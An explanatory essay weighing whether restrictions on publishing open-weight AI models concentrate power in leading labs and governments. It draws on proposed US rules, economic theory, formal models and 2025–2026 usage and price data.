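# Do limits on releasing open-weight AI models concentrate power in leading labs and governments?

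## What are open-weight models, and which limits on their release are in dispute?

An open-weight model is an AI system whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on computers that their developers control, and users reach them over the internet. Because a developer cannot take published weights back, legislators and officials, especially in the United States, have proposed rules that would forbid, delay or set conditions on publication. Critics reply that such rules would leave AI to a handful of companies and the states that oversee them. The signatories of an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published argue that relying on closed models weakens competition and leaves the technology with a few providers.

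### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through many layers of multiplication and addition, using other numbers called weights, or parameters. The result is a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that could come next. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them slightly, many times, over an enormous body of text so that the model predicts better. The trained weights are saved as a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the legal-technology trade press.

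Anyone who has the files can run the model if they have enough computing power. A model as large as K3 needs far more memory than a home computer has, but others are small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use such a model to diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights for a new task or style. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training. This is much of the reason published weights are valuable to people who could not have paid for that training themselves. A closed model's developer may also offer fine-tuning, but as a service on its own terms and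 under its supervision.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller puts many questions to a stronger model and trains a different model to give similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights, so keeping weights secret does not fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities. In July 2026 a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of having built K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. A Moonshot executive had denied such accusations the day before. ComplexDiscovery notes that distillation itself is standard practice in the industry, and the dispute is over permission and scale.

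### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and decides who may use the model, through what interface and for what purpose. An open-weight model has public weights, but the data and code used to produce them may not be public. A fully open-source model includes the weights, data and code, so outsiders can study how it was made and, with enough money, rebuild it.

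People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, but fully open models are rare. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard definition of open-source AI and found that none supplied the account of training data that the definition asks for. Exceptions outside that group include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that even a three-way division is too coarse, since computing power, data, code, weights and the instructions that steer a deployed model can each be more or less open. They have a point, but the weights are what matter for release restrictions, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without asking permission.

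The word "licence" also has two meanings here. It can mean the terms of use that a developer attaches to a model's weights. Moonshot's terms for K3, for example, allow downloading, self-hosting and fine-tuning, but a high-revenue business needs a separate agreement to resell the model as a service. In this debate, licensing means a rule that developers must get a government's permission before releasing a model.

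According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed models, and the strongest from the United States is Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind. In October, before the weights of K3.1 Pro were public, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, highest among the models that people could already download.

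### What a developer gives up on publication

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. It can delete the files from its own site, but not from the machines of people who have copied them. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can retire it quickly.

The developer also loses the power to keep safeguards in place. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but those refusals depend on the weights, so someone who holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, discusses this risk alongside the impossibility of recalling released weights. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

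A developer that releases a model's weights also loses most of its ability to see how people use the model. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, where the developer can log it, look for abuse and close an account. A downloaded model runs on someone else's machine, so requests to it don't pass through those systems. Public repositories such as Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, show how many altered versions people have posted, but they don't count private copies.

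Each of these losses for the developer gives users more control. Amazon (2026) advertised Ergo's open weights by saying that customers want to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. The developer still keeps more than the debate sometimes suggests. It has its training methods, and it can sell a hosted version, sue over a breach of its terms if it learns of one, and decide not to publish the next model.

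### Which limits are in dispute

Proposals to restrict release differ considerably in what they require and who must comply. Most of the examples below are American drafts or threats that may never become law.

- Prior licensing. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let Washington block models it considers unsafe, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. A veto of this kind comes close to a licence. It binds developers, before release.
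- Mandatory testing. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2026, would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On that account it binds the leading American labs and leaves Moonshot or Amazon alone.
- Duties that persist after release. Under a House bill of July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a duty binds the developer for as long as the model is in use.
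- Liability. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people whom AI systems harm to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It binds developers too, but only once something has gone wrong.
- Export controls. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, in the country or outside it, could have its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts. These controls bind whoever supplies the model, and through the supplier its foreign users.
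- Bans on using or buying foreign models. In the summer of 2026 some US officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*. A ban on use binds people and firms at home, since the developer is out of reach.
- A developer's own choice to withhold. Moonshot first sold K3.1 Pro only as a service, on 23 October, and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the time. This binds nobody except the developer, and it is not a rule at all. It belongs here because users end up in the same position as under a prohibition, for as long as it lasts.

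A rule can prevent open-weight release without mentioning it. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release about as well as any other developer, if it can pay for the testing, but it cannot control the model after release. If Moonshot received a shutdown order for K3, it could switch off its own paid service but could not reach the copies that others have downloaded. Nobel and colleagues likewise conclude that developers of frontier open-weight models could not have met the post-release obligations in California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A duty to control a model after release therefore works as a ban on publishing its weights, even if the drafters did not intend one, unless they write an exception for copies outside the developer's control.

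Liability is harder to classify. It does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but a developer that is liable for what strangers do with altered copies, and cannot monitor them, may well decide not to release the weights. The strength of this effect depends on whether the developer is liable for harm that someone else's fine-tuning made possible.

Export controls have so far tended to apply to closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that covered certain closed weights and excluded published ones. The next administration dropped it within months. The June 2026 directive also concerned closed models. Among measures against foreign developers, sanctions on Moonshot could stop Americans from dealing with the company. Adding it to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties, would mainly limit what Americans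 may export to it and would not in itself forbid anyone to run K3.

De facto licensing falls between a legal requirement and a free choice, because no law requires developers to get prior permission but they cannot safely do without it. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, expressly rules out mandatory licensing but invites developers to show the government their models before release. Whether this stays voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines.

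Few AI companies openly defend an outright ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not sign the industry letter, wrote in July 2026 that his company had never advocated such a ban, and proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The commentary in Tech Policy Press similarly calls bans a terrible idea and exemptions from risk-reduction duties a mistake. Most of the current disagreement is therefore about which conditions to impose, which models they should cover, and whether developers of open-weight models can meet them.

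### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a market, or of control over AI, that its few largest holders have. For markets, economists commonly measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each firm's percentage market share gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies call a market "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800.

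In a hypothetical market for AI services, three closed labs have 40, 30 and 15 per cent of sales, and three small companies that host open-weight models for paying customers have 5 per cent each. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 2,800. If a release restriction cut off the supply of new open weights, the small companies closed, and their customers moved to the labs in proportion to the labs' existing shares, those shares would become roughly 47, 35 and 18 per cent. The index would rise to about 3,770.

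The figure depends heavily on what one counts. Many users of open weights run the model on their own machines and pay no AI company, so they don't appear in sales figures. Suppose they accounted for a fifth of all use in this market before the restriction. Each seller's share of use is then a fifth smaller than its share of sales, and the sellers' part of the index falls to 0.8² × 2,800, or 1,792. If each self-hosting user counts as a separate tiny supplier, these users add almost nothing to that figure. If the entire fifth is instead credited to a single developer that published the weights, it adds 20² = 400, for a total of 2,192. The lower figure seems more accurate for today's use, since that developer can neither raise the price of a downloaded model nor cut anyone off. It is less convincing for the future, because the same users may depend on that developer for the next version.

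Entrenchment means that those who already lead are protected from rivals who would otherwise displace or constrain them. A market can be concentrated without entrenchment if customers can easily leave and new firms can easily enter. Regulatory capture happens when firms steer regulation to serve themselves rather than the public, either by pressuring the regulator or because it depends on them.

### Power in firms and power in states

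The claim that release restrictions "concentrate power" can refer to power held by leading labs or by governments, and a single rule can increase one while reducing the other. The export directive of June 2026 is the clearest example. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. The government gained more control over AI, and a leading firm lost business. Auditing only the largest labs would have a similar but milder effect, giving the state more power and those labs somewhat less freedom.

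When a developer chooses to stop publishing weights, companies control more but officials gain no new authority. Licensing could increase both corporate and government power if officials gained a veto over releases and only the biggest firms could afford to apply. Critics fear this combination most, and demonstrating it requires separate evidence about the market and the state.

It also matters which state gains power. Chinese open weights give users an alternative to the American labs, which reduces concentration among firms. But Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's approach in telecoms by giving the models away, selling the technology around them and profiting from the resulting dependence. If she is right, an American ban on those models would weaken Beijing's influence, strengthen Washington's and give the American labs more customers.

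## Why would limits on release concentrate power, and who argues that they do?

An American ban on Chinese weights would probably send customers to the American labs. Critics of release restrictions argue more broadly that when a rule removes or deters open-weight releases, users lose an alternative to closed models. In their view, the incumbent labs can then charge more and decide who gets access to what, and a government that wants to steer AI has only a few companies to deal with.

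Each step depends on the earlier ones. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 41 per cent likely. The earlier steps can also happen without the later ones, for instance if prices rise but the state gains nothing.

| Step | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|
| A rule removes or deters open releases | Developers meet the rule and go on publishing, or would have stopped publishing anyway |
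| Users lose an alternative | Older or foreign open weights remain good enough, or few people could have run the new ones |
| Incumbent labs gain power over prices and access | Closed labs compete hard enough with one another to hold prices down |
| A state can govern AI through a few companies | The state already had that power, or courts and resisting firms stop it from using it |

Some developers have been withholding weights without any rule requiring it. The technology blogger Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, points out that Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private and that Alibaba has offered some models first, or only, as a hosted service. A ban would take nothing away where developers would have kept the weights private anyway for commercial reasons, but the open-weight releases of K3, K3.1 Pro and Ergo in 2026 suggest that it would still deprive users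 of some models.

### The case against licensing, 2023 to 2025

In the summer of 2023 a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards and licences for the most capable models. Howard (2023) published an early reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, argues that nobody can ensure a general-purpose model is never used for harm, any more than they could with a computer or a pen. He argues that a rule requiring safe models would therefore confine the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while whoever holds the weights keeps the model's full abilities. The holders can fine-tune the model, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Licensing would make it even harder to catch up, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as what the leaders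 already have. The licensing board would be, in Howard's words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard's warning applies only if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also when the safety case for restriction is most serious. He argues that broad access would still be safer than a monopoly because most people would use such models to create and protect. Whether he is right depends on how well people could use the models to defend against attacks, which the economics of competition can't settle. *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, nonetheless endorsed the essay's "basic truths" and suggested adding them to a formal model of AI regulation.

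In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that governments could not enforce licensing for long, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They also argued that licensing would leave the best models to a handful of companies. Besides the effect on prices, they worried that if thousands of applications ran on one model, a single flaw would expose all of them. A job applicant whom the model scored badly might be rejected by every employer that used it, and a few providers would decide what speech is acceptable.

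These two claims are in tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce does not shut anyone out. Both can be true if some developers obey the rule and others don't, because the legal market then concentrates while dangerous models still circulate. An American rule seems likely to have this effect, since it would bind American developers while weights kept arriving from abroad. Their cost argument, though, is about catching up with an older standard. They accepted that GPT-4-level models were expensive to train, so licensing could have kept newcomers from the frontier even while older abilities spread.

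In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same worry when they compare nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI, with resilience, which tries to make society better able to withstand its misuse. They argue that nonproliferation concentrates control and so creates single points of failure, which makes it a poor precaution even for people who take the risks seriously.

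Others made milder claims. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* drew more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories included the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Meta's Yann LeCun and the chief executive of the open-weight developer Mistral. They accepted that open models carry risks but warned that a rush to "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power, wording that leaves room for other regulation. In comments to the Commerce Department, CDT (2024) opposed broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks, and a joint letter described by Mozilla (2024) urged "great caution" about regulating publication.

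### Start-ups and prices in 2026

By July 2026 the dispute had moved from licences for frontier models to American access to Chinese ones, and the critics talked more about customers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that start-ups would bear the cost of restrictions. It says they build products from cheap models that they can modify, and restrictions would push them towards "a handful of proprietary APIs", the paid interfaces through which software sends requests to a closed model. The incumbents calling for restrictions would then set the price. The Initiative also cites research that values open-source software at $8.8 trillion, but that figure covers software of every kind and doesn't show what open weights are worth.

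Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues from law and economics that a ban on open weights would do little to hurt Chinese labs, since free downloads bring them no revenue that Washington could cut off. The ban would give a few American firms legal protection from competition, and firms with such protection spend money on keeping it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that the resulting concentration can in turn lead to more restriction, because a market dominated by a few closed providers invites regulatory capture, and a captured regulator writes rules that keep newcomers out. The commentary draws a comparison with Chinese electric cars. Steep US tariffs largely keep these cars out of the country and, by its account, have left American buyers with higher prices and less choice.

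Most of these writers are technologists, lawyers or campaigners. They rely on economic ideas that are older than AI, and working through those ideas shows where the argument needs empirical evidence.

### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals respond by charging more or selling less, which pushes up the market price. The firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money for a time or bankrupt a rival.

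Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $20 billion and a start-up has $20 million. A new rule costs each of them $5 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.025 per cent of the lab's revenue and 25 per cent of the start-up's. If the start-up had a profit margin of 15 per cent, its $3 million profit becomes a $2 million loss. If it then closes, and this lets the lab raise prices by 0.1 per cent without losing sales, the lab collects another $20 million, four times what the rule cost it. The lab could therefore gain from the rule even if it sincerely objected to the paperwork.

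The result depends on the cost being fixed. A charge of 0.1 per cent of revenue would cost the lab $20 million and the start-up $20,000, and an exemption for small firms would spare the start-up the charge. Some open-weight developers are also large. Amazon could easily pay $5 million, so this version of the argument explains the loss of releases from start-ups and universities better than the loss of Ergo.

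The cost of a rule can also discourage open releases regardless of the developer's size, because a developer weighs that cost against the revenue from the release, and a free download brings in little. A large company that earns $4 million a year from hosting a model it also gives away would lose money on the release after paying the $5 million bill. The same bill would make no difference to a closed model that earns billions.

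### Duties that no developer of open weights can meet

Developers cannot monitor or recall weights that others have downloaded, however much they spend. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a think tank's submission on European policy, observes that thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate. Suppose a law required every developer to watch for misuse and shut off offenders, at a cost of one dollar per user. A closed lab could comply by paying. Amazon could not comply for downloaded copies of Ergo any more than a graduate student could, and neither a subsidy nor a longer deadline would help.

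Duties of this kind affect open-weight developers of any size, whereas fixed costs mainly burden small developers. These duties may therefore concentrate the market more than fixed costs do, because they remove the well-funded open-weight developers that compete most seriously with the incumbents. Exempting small firms would not prevent this.

The effect of a limit also depends on the penalty for breaching it. If the penalty were a fixed fine of $10 million, a rich company might accept the fine as the price of publishing. Few would publish if they faced unlimited damages or a court order against publication.

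A requirement that applies before release can also work as a ban if no open model can meet it. Some open models will pass a test for dangerous abilities, but none might be able to pass a test of whether their refusals survive fine-tuning, because refusals take so little effort to remove. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company, in the rest of its title, of only wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic proposes safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and whether the accusation is fair depends on what a model would have to do to pass.

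### How an open model limits a closed model's price

In 1982 the economist William Baumol argued that the mere threat of competition may force even a monopolist to charge a competitive price if its market is "contestable". A market is contestable if a newcomer could enter, undercut the monopolist and leave without losing what it had spent.

Training a frontier model does not fit this description, because the money can't be recovered if the model fails. Alderson concedes this but thinks the mechanism still applies, because a great many customers would switch to open weights if the closed labs raised their prices fivefold overnight. The theory better fits a hosting company that downloads published weights and rents machines by the hour. Such a company has sunk almost nothing, so the market for running existing open models is close to contestable.

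How much discipline this imposes depends on quality. Suppose a customer values a finished task at $10 if a closed model does it and at $7 if an open model does, because the open one makes more mistakes. Running the open model costs $1. The customer can therefore gain $6 by using the open model, and will choose the closed one only if it leaves at least as much. The closed lab can charge at most $4. Without the open model, a lab that was the only seller could charge up to $10. In general:

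highest price = (value of closed model − value of open model) + cost of running the open model

The limit disappears once the open model costs more to run than it is worth to the customer, which could happen because it does the task badly or because it is expensive to run. Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes in the essay *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* that newer models do more computing for each query, which favors large companies even when the weights are free.

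Existing open models would remain available after a ban on new releases. Suppose the closed model improves until the task is worth $15 to the customer, while the value from the last open model stays at $7. The highest price the lab can charge rises to $9. The customer still gains $6, and the lab keeps the entire value of the improvement. A restriction could therefore hurt customers without any sudden jump in prices, by letting the lab charge them the full value of later improvements.

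All of this assumes a single closed seller. If two labs offered equally good closed models that cost $2 a task to run, and competed hard, the price would settle near $2 with or without the open model. Open weights therefore protect customers only to the extent that the closed labs don't compete. Alderson fears an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each avoids starting a price war. How close today's market is to either condition is a factual question that can't be settled by the theory alone.

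Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, sees it as a drawback that open weights reduce the labs' income. According to Stout, Ball argues that open weights discourage investment in better models, and that a world relying on them would end up with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. If he is right, openness itself leads to state power. Stout replies that private firms have supplied open-source software for decades, and that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that free substitutes will end investment in it. In the example above, Stout is right that investment survives, since the lab still sells its model for $4. But that is $6 less than it could otherwise have charged, and some of that money might have paid for the next model. So Ball's milder claim, that open weights slow progress at the frontier, is harder to dismiss.

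### From a few companies to the state

Civil-liberties groups are less concerned with prices than with government control. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony given for EFF to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Guariglia (2026) defended companies' right to release new models "without the need to ask the government for permission". He thought governments could deal with the security risks by hardening their own computer systems. He also counted five American companies at the frontier of AI development. A government that wants user records, or wants a model to stop answering some kind of question, has to reach every supplier. That is manageable with five suppliers, but people who run downloaded weights have no supplier for the government to reach.

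In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives the example of a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, its company receives her questions and may have to hand them to the authorities. She also may not have a bank card that the company accepts. A lower price would not help her, and the price formula leaves out users like her, for whom the closed model has no value. Gladstein admits that the models that fit on a phone are still too weak for the work he has in mind, so at present the benefit goes to activists with better hardware.

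In *Open vs. Closed*, Stanley (2025) argues that open research makes it less likely that any one company or nation will dominate language models, though he does not discuss licensing. His best example is DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that avoided subjects the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned the weights to remove the censorship. Stanley is unsure how thoroughly fine-tuning can do this, but outsiders could not have tried it on a closed model. In *Openness in AI development*, published by the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) also presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI.

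A state may not find a few large companies easy to control. EFF recounts that when the Pentagon moved to punish Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, a court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. A small hosting company might have given in. A state may have fewer companies to pressure in a concentrated industry, but each has more lawyers to resist that pressure. Anthropic itself worries about concentration of power in China. Its position paper treats the openness of Chinese models as far less important than the backing they receive from an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States.

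### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle proposed an explanation for why some rules that protect incumbents attract sincere support. American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who had the Sunday trade to themselves once the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave the laws a public justification, and the bootleggers quietly helped. George Stigler's older theory of regulatory capture explains such rules mainly by an industry's demand for protection, while Yandle adds the role of people who believe in the rule.

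Critics of release restrictions compare safety researchers to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, and incumbent labs to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. The comparison fits opponents of restrictions just as well. Civil-liberties groups argue for open weights on principle, and NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, comes from a company that sells chips to anyone who runs a model. The comparison also doesn't show whether open release does harm, but it does suggest a way to test the labs' motives. An incumbent lab that wanted protection would prefer duties that only closed models can meet, just as a bootlegger would want legal shops shut rather than a rule that makes every seller check the quality of the whisky. A lab's support for tests that open models can pass would therefore be evidence against that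 motive.

### What formal models predict

Two recent papers analyze parts of this dispute mathematically. In both, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine. They share the revenue, and a regulator sets the rules before either invests.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, let the generalist choose how open to make its model, from 0 (withheld from everyone) to 1 (fully open). More openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist but costs the generalist revenue, which it replaces only partly with reputation. The specialist then improves the model's performance by

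ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

where ω is openness, δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model and c is the cost of running the model. With an even split and c at 0.01, the improvement is 0.495 at full openness, about 0.19 at half openness and under 0.03 at a tenth. If a release restriction pushed openness down and the split stayed the same, most of the specialist's contribution would vanish. That supports the critics on the loss to firms that build on open models.

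The rule that Qiu and colleagues study works the other way round, however. It fines generalists whose models fall short of a set level of openness, in the spirit of the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some duties. A generalist opens its model to the required level θ, and no further, only if the fine is at least

θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here α₀ is the model's performance before adaptation, α₁ is its performance afterwards, and ε is the generalist's gain in reputation. The required fine grows with the openness demanded and with the revenue the generalist would give up. If the fine is too low, the generalist pays it and keeps its model closed, and both firms lose. If the openness demanded and the fine are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model.

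Between those extremes, a rule can do some good. When the original model is weak, some combinations of fine and threshold leave both firms better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. When it is strong, a higher threshold helps the specialist at the generalist's expense. Regulation can therefore help newcomers that build on someone else's model. Qiu and colleagues do not include a rival generalist, and they leave competition with a closed incumbent to later work. They also assume that openness is generally good and ignore misuse. They mention an earlier model, by Xu and others, in which partial openness leaves developers and consumers worse off than no openness, because early specialists hold back their effort to outcompete later ones.

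Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask who should bear a safety rule. In the simplest version of their model revenue depends only on how safe the final product is. The generalist invests first and the specialist adds to its work. For an even split of revenue, their formulas and the minimum standards they use as examples give these results:

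| Rule | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the rule applies only to the specialist, the generalist spends nothing on safety because it knows the specialist must reach the minimum anyway. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would be with no rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist backfires in this way.

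When the rule sets a minimum for each firm, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Both would have gained by promising each other to invest, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise, and the rule makes it binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could be why firms sometimes ask for regulation. So a lab that calls for rules may be a bootlegger, or it may want a guarantee that its business partners will also invest in safety.

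The middle row of the table is a problem for some of the critics. Howard would regulate the uses of AI rather than the development of models, but in this example a weak rule on uses moves profit from the smaller firm to the maker of the general model. This happens only if that maker takes a share of the revenue. A maker that gave its weights away would, in this economic model, have spent nothing on safety in the first place, so a rule on uses could not make it spend less. A weak rule on uses is therefore a greater risk to start-ups that pay for access to closed models than to those that fine-tune free weights.

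## How far do open-weight models check the leading labs today?

Open-weight models now process a large share of the text that businesses send to AI models through several big marketplaces, but they account for a small share of the spending. Suppliers measure and charge for this traffic in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Nobody counts tokens worldwide, and the best public figures come from gateways, companies that give customers a single connection to many rival models. Each gateway's figures cover only its own customers.

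### Share of use and share of spending

Estimates of open models' share of tokens on the gateway OpenRouter in 2025 range from about a fifth to 45 per cent. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily data between May and September 2025 and found that open models processed 20.7 per cent of tokens on average and earned 4.2 per cent of revenue. They estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the whole market. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used OpenRouter's own records of 100 trillion tokens and put the open share at about a third by late 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe a rise to 45 per cent in August 2025 and a fall to 25 per cent by December, although their introduction puts the share below 30 per cent throughout.

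All of the earlier figures for open-weight use are now out of date. On the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 36 per cent in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) reported that they accounted for 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of estimated spending in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put their token share above 70 per cent by October. The open-weight share on OpenRouter also rose, from 26.8 to 71.7 per cent in a year, if the figures are correct in SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy* (2026), a machine-written digest of a company announcement.

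| Sample | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel's gateway | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks' gateway | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks' gateway | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |

*Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from Databricks, a data-management firm, that probably come closest to representing ordinary large companies. Databricks draws them from thousands of enterprises, whereas OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young start-ups.

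Gateway data omit much of the use of closed models, including ChatGPT subscriptions and large direct contracts with the labs. They also omit companies that run open models themselves or rent them from a specialist host. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every existing measure of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He reports that one host, Fireworks, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customized by its customers alone. That is more than the entire traffic of OpenRouter, the gateway on which most of the research relies. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens a week in late November, or 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

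In a much-quoted estimate, the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put three providers' combined share of enterprise use of paid model interfaces at 88 per cent. Its survey of about 500 American decision-makers in late 2025 credited Anthropic with 40 per cent, OpenAI with 27 and Google with 21. Those three shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The survey predates the surge of 2026, but spending has shifted much less than token use. On Vercel's gateway, the four largest closed labs still took 89 per cent of spending in July 2026, down from at least 93 per cent in each of the previous seven months.

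### Prices

Weighted by use, open models on OpenRouter in mid-2025 cost about 16 per cent as much as closed ones and scored about 90 per cent as well on a test of graduate-level science. Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal benchmark scores, and their regression implies that open models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones (the coefficient for open models on the logarithm of price is −2.00).

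The discount on open models has barely changed. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models' list prices, finds that closed models cost a median 5.6 times as much as open ones, with no measurable trend since 2023. In Vercel's August data, open models accounted for 56 per cent of tokens but 14 per cent of spending, so an open token cost 13 per cent as much as a closed one. The discount is smaller near the frontier. By Mozilla's estimate, the best open model on 1 September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on a general index of ability and cost 60 per cent as much.

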